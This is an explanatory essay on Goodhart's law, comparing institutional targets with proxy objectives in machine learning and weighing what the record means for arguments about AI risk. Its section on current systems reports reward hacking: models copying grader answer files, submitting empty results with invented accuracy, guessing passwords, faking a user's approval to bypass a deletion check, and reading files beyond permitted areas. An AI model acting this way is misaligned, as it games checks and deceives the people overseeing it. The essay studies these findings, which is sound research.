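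To test safeguards, officials could audit 2% of records in some randomly chosen offices and 20% in others, with the same reward for meeting the target and the same fine for a false record. False reporting should be more common where audits are rare. At the end, researchers would have to check the same number of records in every office, because offices with more audits would otherwise appear to have more false records. If false reporting were equally common in both groups, people who credit audits for a target's success would need another explanation.

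The second condition that John and colleagues propose can also be tested. Before a batch of targets takes effect, independent experts could rate how easily staff could raise each measure without serving the goal. Suppose they rate 100 measures as easy to raise this way and 100 as hard. If 30 of the easy ones and 10 of the hard ones lose accuracy within five years, the theory has passed a test that it could have failed. If 20 of each do, either the condition is wrong or experts can't tell in advance when it holds. Either way, the condition is of little use for predicting which targets will fail.

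## How often do proxy objectives work in machine learning?

Some of these tests are easier to run in machine learning than in government offices, because researchers can train a model towards the same target thousands of times. In a simulation, they can also know the true goal exactly. There are also many cases to study, because training adjusts a model to improve a score, and the score always stands in for something else the developers want.

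### Four kinds of stand-in

Suppose a clinic wants a program that recognises skin cancer in photographs of future patients. Nobody has those photographs yet, so engineers train a model on 10,000 old ones that doctors have labelled. Training gradually adjusts the model's settings to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are. A large model can also reduce the loss by memorising the training photographs. After ten passes through them, it might classify 90% of them and 84% of new ones correctly. After fifty passes, it might classify all of the training photographs correctly but only 80% of new ones.

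Strathern's sentence is nearly always right about the training examples, because a model's score on examples it has trained on overstates how well it does on new ones. Engineers have dealt with this for decades by holding back some labelled photographs and judging the model on those. They can also stop training when the held-out score stops improving, which in this case happens after ten passes. The training score is then 6 points too high, but the clinic still gets a program that is right 84% of the time.

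Language models are first trained to predict the next word of existing text. The loss for each word is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next, so it is 1 if p was a half and 3 if p was an eighth. Developers care little about predicting the next word of an old web page, but a model that can complete "The capital of Australia is" has learned something useful. The training text is so large that a model is usually trained on a passage only a few times, which makes memorising a poor way to lower the loss. The proxy fails where the writers were wrong, because the best prediction of a mistaken forum post includes the mistake.

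Developers therefore train the model further on human ratings. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the "reward model") learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this process using a "gold standard" reward function as the true goal. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports their finding that the true score first rose and then fell as training continued. The effect was weaker with larger reward models and more training data.

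A common safeguard is to charge the model for drifting away from its starting point. Training then maximises

reward model's score − β × ln(new probability / old probability)

where the two probabilities are how likely the new model and the starting model are to give that answer, and β sets the size of the charge. With β at 0.5, an answer that has become 100 times as likely costs 2.3 points, so it has to score much better than the alternatives to be worth it. The charge doesn't correct the reward model's errors, but it limits how hard training can search for them.

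Developers can also use automatic checks, such as comparing a sum with the known answer or running a program against a set of tests. These checks take few resources, but a model can sometimes pass them without doing the task. If the tests for a sorting program use only three lists, the program can store the three sorted lists and return the right one. Developers respond by hiding some tests and locking the files that do the scoring. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports on three small models that learned such tricks and were trained against automatic checks. On a set of programming problems, 10% to 14% of their solutions that passed the visible tests were hacks.

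### Did repeated use ruin the test sets?

Held-out data can become a target as well. Suppose researchers try 1,000 models that all have a true accuracy of 80%, and publish only the best score. If the test has 10,000 pictures and the models' errors are independent, the best model will score about 81.3% by luck. With only 100 pictures, the best model will score about 92%.

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the same two collections of labelled pictures, for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets to measure the effect of this tuning. They took pictures from the same sources and followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could. All the models did worse on the new pictures.

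| Model | Original test | New test | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, an early ImageNet model | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |
| Best ImageNet model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |
| An early CIFAR-10 model | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 points |
| Best CIFAR-10 model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points |

The newest models generally lost the least accuracy, which suggests that tuning did not cause the falls, since their designers had the longest history of results to tune against. Each extra point on the old test went with 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues think the new pictures were slightly harder, and they could recover the old ImageNet scores almost exactly by using only the easiest candidates. Newer models may also cope better with hard pictures, which could hide a little tuning. The models' ranking hardly changed, so the old scores remained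 a very good guide to which model was better, although they were poor forecasts of accuracy on new pictures.

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, provides a larger sample and avoids the problem of harder pictures. It splits each test set in two, usually at random. Contestants see their scores on the public part during the competition, and scores on the hidden part decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

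Roelofs and colleagues found little sign that contestants had overfitted by tuning their models to quirks of the public part. Among the 34 competitions scored by simple accuracy, five had unusually large gaps. Four of these had very small test sets or data from only seven people, and the fifth had a split that wasn't properly random. The best submissions showed some overfitting, but typically less than one percentage point. One competition received more than 35,000 submissions without a large effect. They suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set, which fits the calculation above.

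Some contestants did overfit. In a competition to detect the Higgs boson, the team leading the public leaderboard fell to eighth on the hidden data. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) attributes the drop to the team semi-automatically adjusting its settings to raise its public score. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows several other competitions with large gaps between public and hidden scores, but it includes some of them because their gaps were the largest.

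Kaggle awards prizes based on the hidden score, so contestants gain little by gaming the public one. The survey is therefore good evidence that repeated feedback rarely makes a large test unreliable, but weaker evidence about tests whose scores are rewarded directly. ImageNet scores did bring researchers publications and prestige, and the ranking of models still held up.

### When does the true reward fall?

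Karwowski and colleagues provide the most direct count of Goodhart effects. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial which actions earn a reward, in small artificial worlds such as grids, grids with a cliff along one edge, and branching trees. In each world they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then mixed the two to make ten proxies that were less and less like the true reward. They trained on each proxy at increasing strength and recorded the true reward at every stage.

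The experiments produced 30,400 data points. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. In the rest, even the strongest training on the wrong reward didn't push the true reward below an earlier peak.

The 19.3% includes any fall in true reward, however small. A program that started with a true reward of 30, peaked at 80 and finished at 70 would count as showing a Goodhart effect, although training had clearly helped, while one that stalled at 35 would not. The share also depends on the mix of proxies, and there would have been fewer falls with proxies closer to the true reward.

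Karwowski and colleagues explain the falls with geometry. They describe each possible behavior by how often the program takes each action in each situation. These descriptions form a solid with flat sides, and each reward is an arrow pointing in the direction that increases that reward fastest.

Suppose a walker in a two-dimensional room follows a proxy arrow pointing due east, but the true goal lies 60° north of east. Each metre east brings 0.5 metres of progress towards the true goal. The walker then meets a wall running south-east and slides along it. Each metre along the wall still brings 0.71 metres of progress east, but takes the walker 0.26 metres further from the true goal.

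The same wall does no harm if the true direction is 30° north of east, because sliding along it still gains 0.26 metres in that direction for each metre walked. If the true direction is 60° south of east, the gain is 0.97 metres, because the wall runs almost the same way. A proxy can therefore point well away from the true direction without making the true objective fall, depending on which walls training hits. The risk of a fall grows as training continues, because each new wall turns the path further from the proxy's direction.

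This leads to a rule for stopping early. If the true arrow is at most θ degrees from the proxy arrow, training should stop once a step of length one gains less than sin θ times the proxy arrow's length. With θ at 60°, the threshold in the room is 0.87, so the walker stops at the wall. With θ at 30°, it is 0.5, and the walker carries on. The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the world, because it stops training whenever some possible true reward would fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. Developers also have to know θ, which is hard to estimate for a goal as vague as "be helpful".

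### How often do current systems cheat?

Krakovna's list of AI systems that gamed their objectives can't show how often this happens, because it doesn't include a total number of systems. Several recent sources do report reward hacking as a proportion. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models long tasks that they could solve honestly. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight models three times on each of 20 coding tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports the AI company's own tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, which it also sells with more safeguards as Fable 5.1. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary, gives figures for an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview.

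| Unit counted | Share with hacking | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks on which at least one model tried to cheat | 90% (18 of 20) | *Coding or Cheating?* |
| Mythos Preview's runs on coding problems with no honest solution | 37.5% | *Reward Hacking* |
| Training episodes in which recent Claude models seemed to look for answers outside the task | About 20–28% | Anthropic |
| Mythos 5.1's runs on unfamiliar computer-use tasks | About 15% | Anthropic |
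| Runs on long tasks with an honest solution, by model | 0–13.9% | Thaman |
| Coding episodes in training in which Mythos 5.1 cheated and earned the reward | About 0.06% | Anthropic |
| Fable 5.1's replies in company use that got round a restriction | Under 0.01% | Anthropic |

The figures range from nearly all to nearly none because they measure different things. Eight models with three runs each on 20 tasks make 480 runs, so cheating attempts on 18 of the tasks could mean attempts in fewer than 4% of the runs or in most of them. The problems with no honest solution are a stress test of what a model does when it can succeed only by cheating.

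In one of Thaman's tasks, a model has to extract certain entries from a large service log, which takes about eight steps to do honestly. In one run, OpenAI's o3 model found a file of answers meant for the grader and copied them in two steps. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small model and report its accuracy. It read the checking program, found that it never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file along with invented results.

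R1-Zero had the highest hacking rate, at 13.9%. DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base model, hacked in 0.6% of cases. R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning, while V3 learned mainly from examples. This suggests that training for reward encourages hacking, though the two models' later training also differed in other ways. Thaman then made cheating harder, for example by removing access to the grader's files. This cut the rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, without lowering the models' success, so much of the hacking depended on opportunities that a careful designer can remove.

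Models that rarely hack easy tasks may hack hard ones more often. The models that hacked least in Thaman's tests hacked more on harder versions of the tasks, and *Coding or Cheating?* also found that more models tended to try hacking when tasks were harder. It adds that earlier reports of reward hacking by Claude models no longer apply to recent ones. When testers told Mythos Preview not to hack, its hacking rate on the impossible problems fell from 37.5% to 20%.

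If the figures for attempts and successes in Anthropic's training covered the same episodes, only about one attempt in 300 would have earned the reward. But Anthropic found that some of its computer-use tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and rewarded it for guessing one. In a later test on other tasks with a login screen, every Claude model tried to guess the password every time. About half of the computer-use training environments either encouraged hacking or left an opening for it. Anthropic had checked these environments with older models that couldn't find the openings. It has since removed them from future training until it can fix them.

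An AI company that uses one of its models to judge how often another cheats has much the same conflict of interest as a hospital timing its own patients. The published rates also leave out any hack the judging model didn't detect. Anthropic did publish the login problem, which made its model look worse.

### Flattery has no good rate

Training on human ratings can make a model sycophantic, or too ready to agree, because people tend to like answers that support their views. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users. The company said that giving weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Early trials with users had gone well, so the proxy, user approval, was improving while the model's behavior got worse.

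Nobody seems to know how often current models flatter people in ordinary use. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 is less sycophantic than its predecessors, based on about 4,100 simulated investigations in which another model probed its behaviour. A judge scored each investigation, and the average depends heavily on which situations the testers chose. Anthropic warns that such scores are mainly useful for comparing models, so they can't be read as the share of conversations that contain flattery.

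### Tests whose answers have leaked

ImageNet stayed useful partly because its test pictures weren't in the training data. Language models, however, train on much of the web, where test questions and answers are freely available. Researchers call a test contaminated when a model has trained on its questions and answers, which can happen without anyone trying to game the score.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults for models to repair, was one of the most widely quoted tests of coding ability until OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. The audit found material flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct repairs. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of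 the official solutions from memory.

These faults have opposite effects on the score, since tests that reject good work lower it and memorised answers raise it. The auditors picked problems that were difficult for the model, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Even if the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed. Leading models scored about 23% on a newer test with private code, while comparable models scored more than 70% on the old one. But the newer test also had longer and harder tasks, so the gap doesn't measure contamination.

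Landgrebe and Smith report a different distortion on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. Picking the best of many results favors lucky ones, which may also have affected central banks' choice of money measures in the 1970s.

These failures don't establish that machines can never match general human intelligence, though Landgrebe and Smith use them to support that claim. A contaminated test shows only that one score is unreliable, and the model may still have the ability being tested. Memorisation can't explain a model's solution to a problem that nobody had solved before.

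### Proof as a target

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) describes such a case. In October 2026, its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof dates from 18 October, and a version in Lean, a computer language for checking proofs, existed by the next day. OpenAI published both on 26 October.

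A proof in Lean has to justify every step from basic axioms and earlier results. A small program called the kernel checks the steps, regardless of who wrote the proof or how elegant it is. A software test tries a program only on a sample of inputs, so a bad program can pass by luck or by recognising the sample, whereas a proof covers every case the theorem mentions. A model can therefore try a million proofs, nearly all of them wrong, and keep one that passes, and that proof will be valid unless the checker has a fault. Strong selection can be dangerous when a measure has occasional huge errors, but it does almost no harm here.

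But Lean doesn't check whether someone has stated the right theorem. For example, its subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that a − b is never negative, which is false in ordinary arithmetic. A theorem's assumptions can also contradict each other, in which case any conclusion follows from them. A model rewarded for proving statements that it wrote itself could exploit mistakes like these.

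Mathematicians can remedy this by reading the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof. If they fix the statement before the search begins, the model has little left to exploit. The target still leaves out things that mathematicians value, such as an explanation of why the theorem is true. Very few goals can be written in Lean at all; nobody has a formal definition of good medical advice, for example.

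### Runs, tasks and harms

The claim that proxies usually work in machine learning could mean that most training runs produce a useful model, that models complete most tasks without reward hacking, or that most systems cause no serious harm.

There is no reliable success rate for training runs, because companies rarely publish the ones they abandon, and the models they sell are a selected group. But a run can succeed even when many of its targets are flawed. About half of Mythos 5.1's computer-use environments allowed or encouraged reward hacking, and the model still beat its predecessors on most tests of ability. Computer use was among the areas where Anthropic reported the largest gains. Reward hacking could explain some of that gain, but probably not all of it.

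How often models exploit a proxy in their tasks depends mainly on how hard the work is and how many loopholes the designers leave. There is much less evidence about serious harm. Anthropic monitored the model's use within the company and found no openly malicious acts. The model did get around some restrictions, including a check that required a user's approval before a deletion, which it passed by inventing a quotation from the user. In external testing, it read files beyond its permitted area in one of thousands of trials and altered nothing outside the test.

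A low failure rate can still mean many failures when a model gives millions of replies a day, and testing may miss rare failures entirely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

The number of hacked tasks may also affect the number of harms. Thaman describes an experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in which a model that learned to hack coding tasks during training also became deceptive and attempted something like sabotage in some later tests. Some changes to the training reduced the effect. A hack that does no damage on its own task can therefore still contribute to harmful behavior on other tasks.

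## What can arguments about AI take from the institutional record?

People who warn about advanced AI often cite Goodhart's law, and a few support it with the record of schools, hospitals and central banks. Whether that record helps them depends on which version of the law their argument requires. Some arguments require that every proxy fails if a system pursues it far enough. Others require that proxies fail more as optimisation gets stronger. The most modest require only a real possibility of a very harmful failure.

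### How AI arguments use the law

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of unsolved problems in designing AI systems that act in the real world, gives Goodhart's name to the way optimisation "amplifies slight differences between what we say we want and what we really want". Demski and Garrabrant expect the four mechanisms on Manheim and Garrabrant's list to appear in turn as optimisation gets stronger, from the mild regressional effect to the adversarial one. A proxy could therefore pass every test under weak optimisation and then fail suddenly. The forum post *Why Agent Foundations?* similarly warns that proxies which look roughly fine "will break down" under a lot of optimisation. It compares this to evolution, which selected humans for reproducing and produced humans who use condoms.

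Some machine-learning researchers go further and claim that optimising a measure effectively leads to much worse results on the underlying goal than doing nothing. They generalise from overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones. But a model can get worse after reaching its best performance and still be better than it was at the start. A skin-cancer program whose accuracy drops from 84% to 80% is still much better than guessing. School testing, a common example of this stronger claim, doesn't clearly fit it either, since No Child Left Behind raised fourth-grade maths scores on a separate national test.

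In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that training never satisfies its objective exactly, and that the objective never captures exactly what the developers want. Under strong optimisation, the resulting gap could turn the system against the developers' goal, which they call a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI, and nobody can identify in advance the point at which this would happen. Since a capable system would also have reasons to keep itself running and resist correction, they expect continued optimisation to end in irreversible loss of control unless developers set a limit.

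In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) state the most sweeping hypothesis, that almost any goal people could give an AI system would lead to human extinction if the system pursued it far enough. They take no position on whether it is true.

Few arguments about AI use evidence from institutions, but *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) draws on real-world case studies of metrics. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) cites research on economics, education and health care and concludes that in human systems "such dynamics are widespread". Its sources, which include Campbell, Strathern and the table of proxy failures by John and colleagues, show that failures occur in many fields, but not that most targets fail. Hadshar doesn't rely on a high failure rate, and concludes only that AI systems will game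 their objectives to some degree, perhaps not severely enough to threaten humanity.

| What the argument needs | Who uses it | What the institutional record adds |
|---|---|---|
| Every proxy fails if pursued far enough | Kovarik and colleagues, as a hypothesis | Some targets clearly helped, but nobody pursued them to the extreme |
| Proxies tend to fail as optimisation gets stronger | Demski and Garrabrant; Maier and colleagues | Some evidence of more gaming under higher stakes, but little of more net harm |
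| Failure is possible and could be very costly | Hadshar | Proof that serious failures happen, but no guide to their cost with powerful AI |

Chicago's schools provide the best institutional support for the claim that stronger optimisation leaves the goal worse served, but the rise in cheating there is evidence about how accurate the test scores were. Stronger pressure doesn't always harm the goal. English hospital waits fell when managers' jobs depended on reducing them, and weak pupils made gains at Texas schools that were threatened with a bad rating.

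### Arguments that rest on theorems

The institutional record can only help us judge whether the assumptions of a proof about proxies describe the world. A hospital meeting its target does not weaken the proof itself.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a robot whose objective includes only some of the things people value. Resources are limited, so having more of one thing eventually means having less of another. If the robot settles at the best possible score, everything its objective leaves out will be at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the robot could take resources from those things and score higher.

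One of their examples is a website whose true value is the sum of four quantities: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of its content and the well-being of its community. The squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The site's designers tell the recommender system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose the four quantities start at the values in the top row of this table and can't fall below zero.

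| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Best possible balance | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Optimisation complete | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the proxy can help at first, because revenue and engagement quality start out low. If the system keeps optimizing it, the site gives up more diversity and well-being than the extra revenue and engagement are worth. But a site that began with 3 of everything would still finish better off, with its total rising from 12 to 14.1.

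Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is that, under certain conditions, optimizing any fixed and incomplete proxy eventually leaves people arbitrarily badly off. Roughly, one condition is that too large a change in any direction makes the world impossible or undesirable. Another is that something the proxy omits can fall far enough. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that there may be a minimum below which it can't fall, as there is for the site that started with 3 of everything. The theorem also can't apply if there is a limit to how bad things can get, though proxies could still do harm then.

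Neth proposes the more realistic condition that something the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and that every attainable world in which it hit the minimum would be worse than today's. The website in the table meets this condition because its best possible total with no diversity is 17.3, below its starting total of 18. Complete optimisation is therefore certain to leave the website worse off. Neth points out that this long-run result does not establish how soon the harm would arrive.

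*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that disastrous proxies can pass almost any imperfect check. In one example, an AI system controls a junction that two trains are approaching. People value the four possible outcomes at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, depending on which, and 0 if both turn and crash. The system assigns the same values to the first three outcomes but values the crash at 1, so it will crash the trains if it optimises fully.

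The proof shows that such proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues say it doesn't show how likely training is to produce one. They expect that if the check is strict, the most natural proxies that pass it will be well aligned. To calculate a probability of disaster, researchers would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible set of values.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, accept that most known reward hacking has been harmless. They study fixed objectives that score only outcomes, not how a system brings them about. A humanoid robot with random controls would fall over and lie there, but a superintelligent robot maximising a random objective might rearrange the whole world to suit that objective. They prove that, under certain conditions, a capable enough system will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply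 an impractically large amount of information about what they want. With the right limit on its capabilities, the same system would produce valuable results.

Their theory therefore allows for a mostly harmless record among weak optimisers. People who think proxies are generally safe expect the same record, so it is hardly evidence for or against the theory.

Maier and colleagues rely on El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorem, in which the outcome depends on how common very large errors are compared with very high values of the goal. They add their own judgement that the harmless case is unlikely, because they think the errors of general-purpose AI can grow in any direction the proxy leaves open. Majka and El-Mhamdi say that measuring how common the dangerous distributions are in real applications would be key to assessing the law's importance. Maier and colleagues also argue that nobody can yet tell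 harmless gaps from dangerous ones. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't make dangerous gaps more likely.

Other arguments rest on experiments with AI, which provide more direct evidence about AI than anything from a school. Karwowski and colleagues found that the true reward rose and then fell in about a fifth of their experiments. Hadshar describes another study in which more capable agents strayed further from the intended goal than less capable ones, sometimes very suddenly.

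### How alike are institutions and AI systems?

Kovarik and colleagues suggest that a model can test an argument only if it includes the process the argument depends on. If Bob argues that Alice's rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves, a model in which the Moon stands still can't test his argument, however accurate it is in other ways. The same requirement applies to analogies, so evidence from institutions can test an argument about AI only if institutions contain the process that the argument depends on.

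Institutional cases have much in common with AI cases. Both a hospital and an AI system can receive rewards for a proxy, get feedback on their scores, and find several ways to raise those scores, some of which don't serve the goal.

People at work usually share some of the goal behind a target. Most nurses want their patients to recover whether or not there is a target, and job-training staff in Corpus Christi favoured applicants with poor prospects even though this could hurt their performance figures. An AI system may pick up similar concerns from human writing and ratings, but its developers can't assume it will.

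Institutions also correct their targets. The US government rewrote its job-training measures several times, and Wales reversed its policy on school league tables after a decade. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that such corrections can produce a series of improvements if people keep updating the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the time. The website's designers, for example, could change the objective once all four values reached 5. This works only if the AI system does not waste resources, change the world faster than people can react, or stop them from changing its objective.

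Neth replies that people would need to know how much each omitted thing matters at every stage, and they use proxies because they don't know this. A simpler policy is to stop when things get worse, which Neth finds plausible for governments and for AI. It requires people to notice the decline in time, which is hard if the damage is delayed or difficult to measure. With AI, the policy also requires a system that lets people switch it off.

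The most important difference between institutions and AI systems may be how many options they search. Suppose there are a million possible plans, and the one with the highest score would be a disaster. A ministry that considers 200 of them at random has a 0.02% chance of finding that plan, while an AI system that checks all of them and picks the highest score will always choose it.

Demski and Garrabrant discuss a remedy called quantilization, in which a system picks at random from the top fraction f of a trusted set of options, as ranked by a measure. If the measure's average error across the whole set is at most c, it will overestimate the chosen option by at most c/f on average. If c is 0.1 points, the limit is 1 point when the system picks from the top tenth, but 100 points when it picks from the top thousandth. These limits are worst cases, and the method still requires someone to find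 a trustworthy set of options.

Some differences between AI and institutions make AI safer. Developers can run a model thousands of times before releasing it, hide some of the tests from it and retrain it, which no ministry can do with its hospitals. Institutions can also find more ways to meet a target than one ministry's list of plans suggests, because staff in hundreds of offices are looking for them.

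### What do past successes and failures show?

A skeptic can argue that if proxies ruin goals by default, people who pursue proxies should usually end up worse off. Institutions have set a huge number of targets, and the reviews don't show that the typical one did net harm. A modest rate of harm should make anyone less confident that proxies ruin goals by default.

A defender of the AI argument can reply that staff optimised for those targets only lightly and under a lot of supervision. They worked limited hours, had consciences and feared inspectors. Hospital targets may therefore be poor evidence of what would happen with a system that searches far harder with nobody watching.

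The skeptic can then point out that the famous failures came from the same kind of setting. Hanoi's rat farmers were ordinary people responding to a small bounty. If the optimisation in English hospitals was too weak to be evidence about AI, so was the optimisation behind the Hanoi rat bounty and Soviet nail quota failures, and writers on AI should stop citing them.

This reply is mostly right, but the defender has a partial answer. If more pressure always makes failure more likely, then failures under light pressure tell us more about strong systems than successes do. A bridge that collapses under a car would also collapse under a lorry, but holding a car doesn't show that a bridge can hold a lorry.

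The bridge argument assumes that more optimisation means more failure, which is part of what the defender has to prove. It also assumes that the causes of failure in institutions apply to AI systems. A Chicago teacher who changed pupils' answers was probably protecting a career, and an AI system may have no similar motive. Greater capability can even reduce failure, since Gao and colleagues found a smaller drop in true performance with larger reward models. Designers can still learn from institutional failures which loopholes to look for, but not how often an AI system will find one.

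### How far should the record change someone's mind?

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much depends on the analogy between institutional targets and AI proxies. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that strongly optimised AI proxies do net harm by default. A large, well-run study then finds that only a tenth of institutional targets did net harm.

If institutions are a good guide to AI, suppose this finding had a 20% chance of appearing if the claim is true and an 80% chance if it is false. If they are no guide at all, suppose it had a 50% chance either way. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that institutions are a good guide would calculate

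chance of the finding if the claim is true = 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.41

chance of the finding if the claim is false = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59

The new probability of the claim is 0.41 / (0.41 + 0.59), or 41%.

| Chance that institutions are a good guide to AI | Probability of the claim after the study |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 30% | 41% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 0% | 50% |

A person's initial estimate affects their final estimate more than the study does. If two people both see a 30% chance that institutions are a good guide to AI, the one who started at 90% would end at 86% and the one who started at 10% would end at 7%, so they would still disagree almost as much as before.

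The real record should move people even less, because nobody has done such a study and the evidence fits a net harm rate of either 5% or 40%. If we replace the 20% and 80% with 40% and 60% to reflect this, the person who started at 50% ends at 47%. Famous failures should hardly move anyone, since we would hear about some whether or not proxies usually do harm.

### How often, and how badly?

How much to worry about a target depends on both how likely it is to fail and how much damage a failure would do. Suppose one kind of target fails 30 times in 100 and does 1 unit of damage each time, while another fails once in 1,000 and does 10,000 units. The average damage per target is 0.3 units for the first kind and 10 for the second, so the second does over 30 times as much damage even though it fails far less often.

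But the expected loss depends on how likely a failure is, as well as how severe. If the severe failure happened once in a billion times, the average loss would be only 0.00001. The proof by Cross and colleagues that disastrous proxies exist is consistent with either rate, so it doesn't establish how large the expected loss is.

Studies of AI can report the frequency and severity of failures separately. Karwowski and colleagues measured both how often the true reward fell and how far it fell from its peak. Hadshar describes a healthcare system in use in 2019 that predicted patients' costs as a proxy for how ill they were. Less money was spent on Black patients because they had unequal access to care, so the system rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. This harm was serious and arose without gaming, but Hadshar found no case up to 2023 in which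 an AI system caused a catastrophe by gaming its objective.

Institutions are a poor guide to the worst that AI could do, since even a badly run hospital can harm only the patients it treats. Neth notes that a failure matters much more if the same AI system is used worldwide. People can also usually recover from a bad institutional target. Sears dropped its pay scheme for mechanics, and a government can abolish a league table.

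Even a low failure rate may be too high if failures are irreversible. If each use of a powerful system carried an independent 0.1% chance of an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one disaster over 1,000 uses would be 63%. Researchers can estimate the failure rate of hospital targets by counting failures, and then fix what went wrong. Kovarik and colleagues point out that nobody should test the extinction hypothesis that way, because the experiment could cause extinction.
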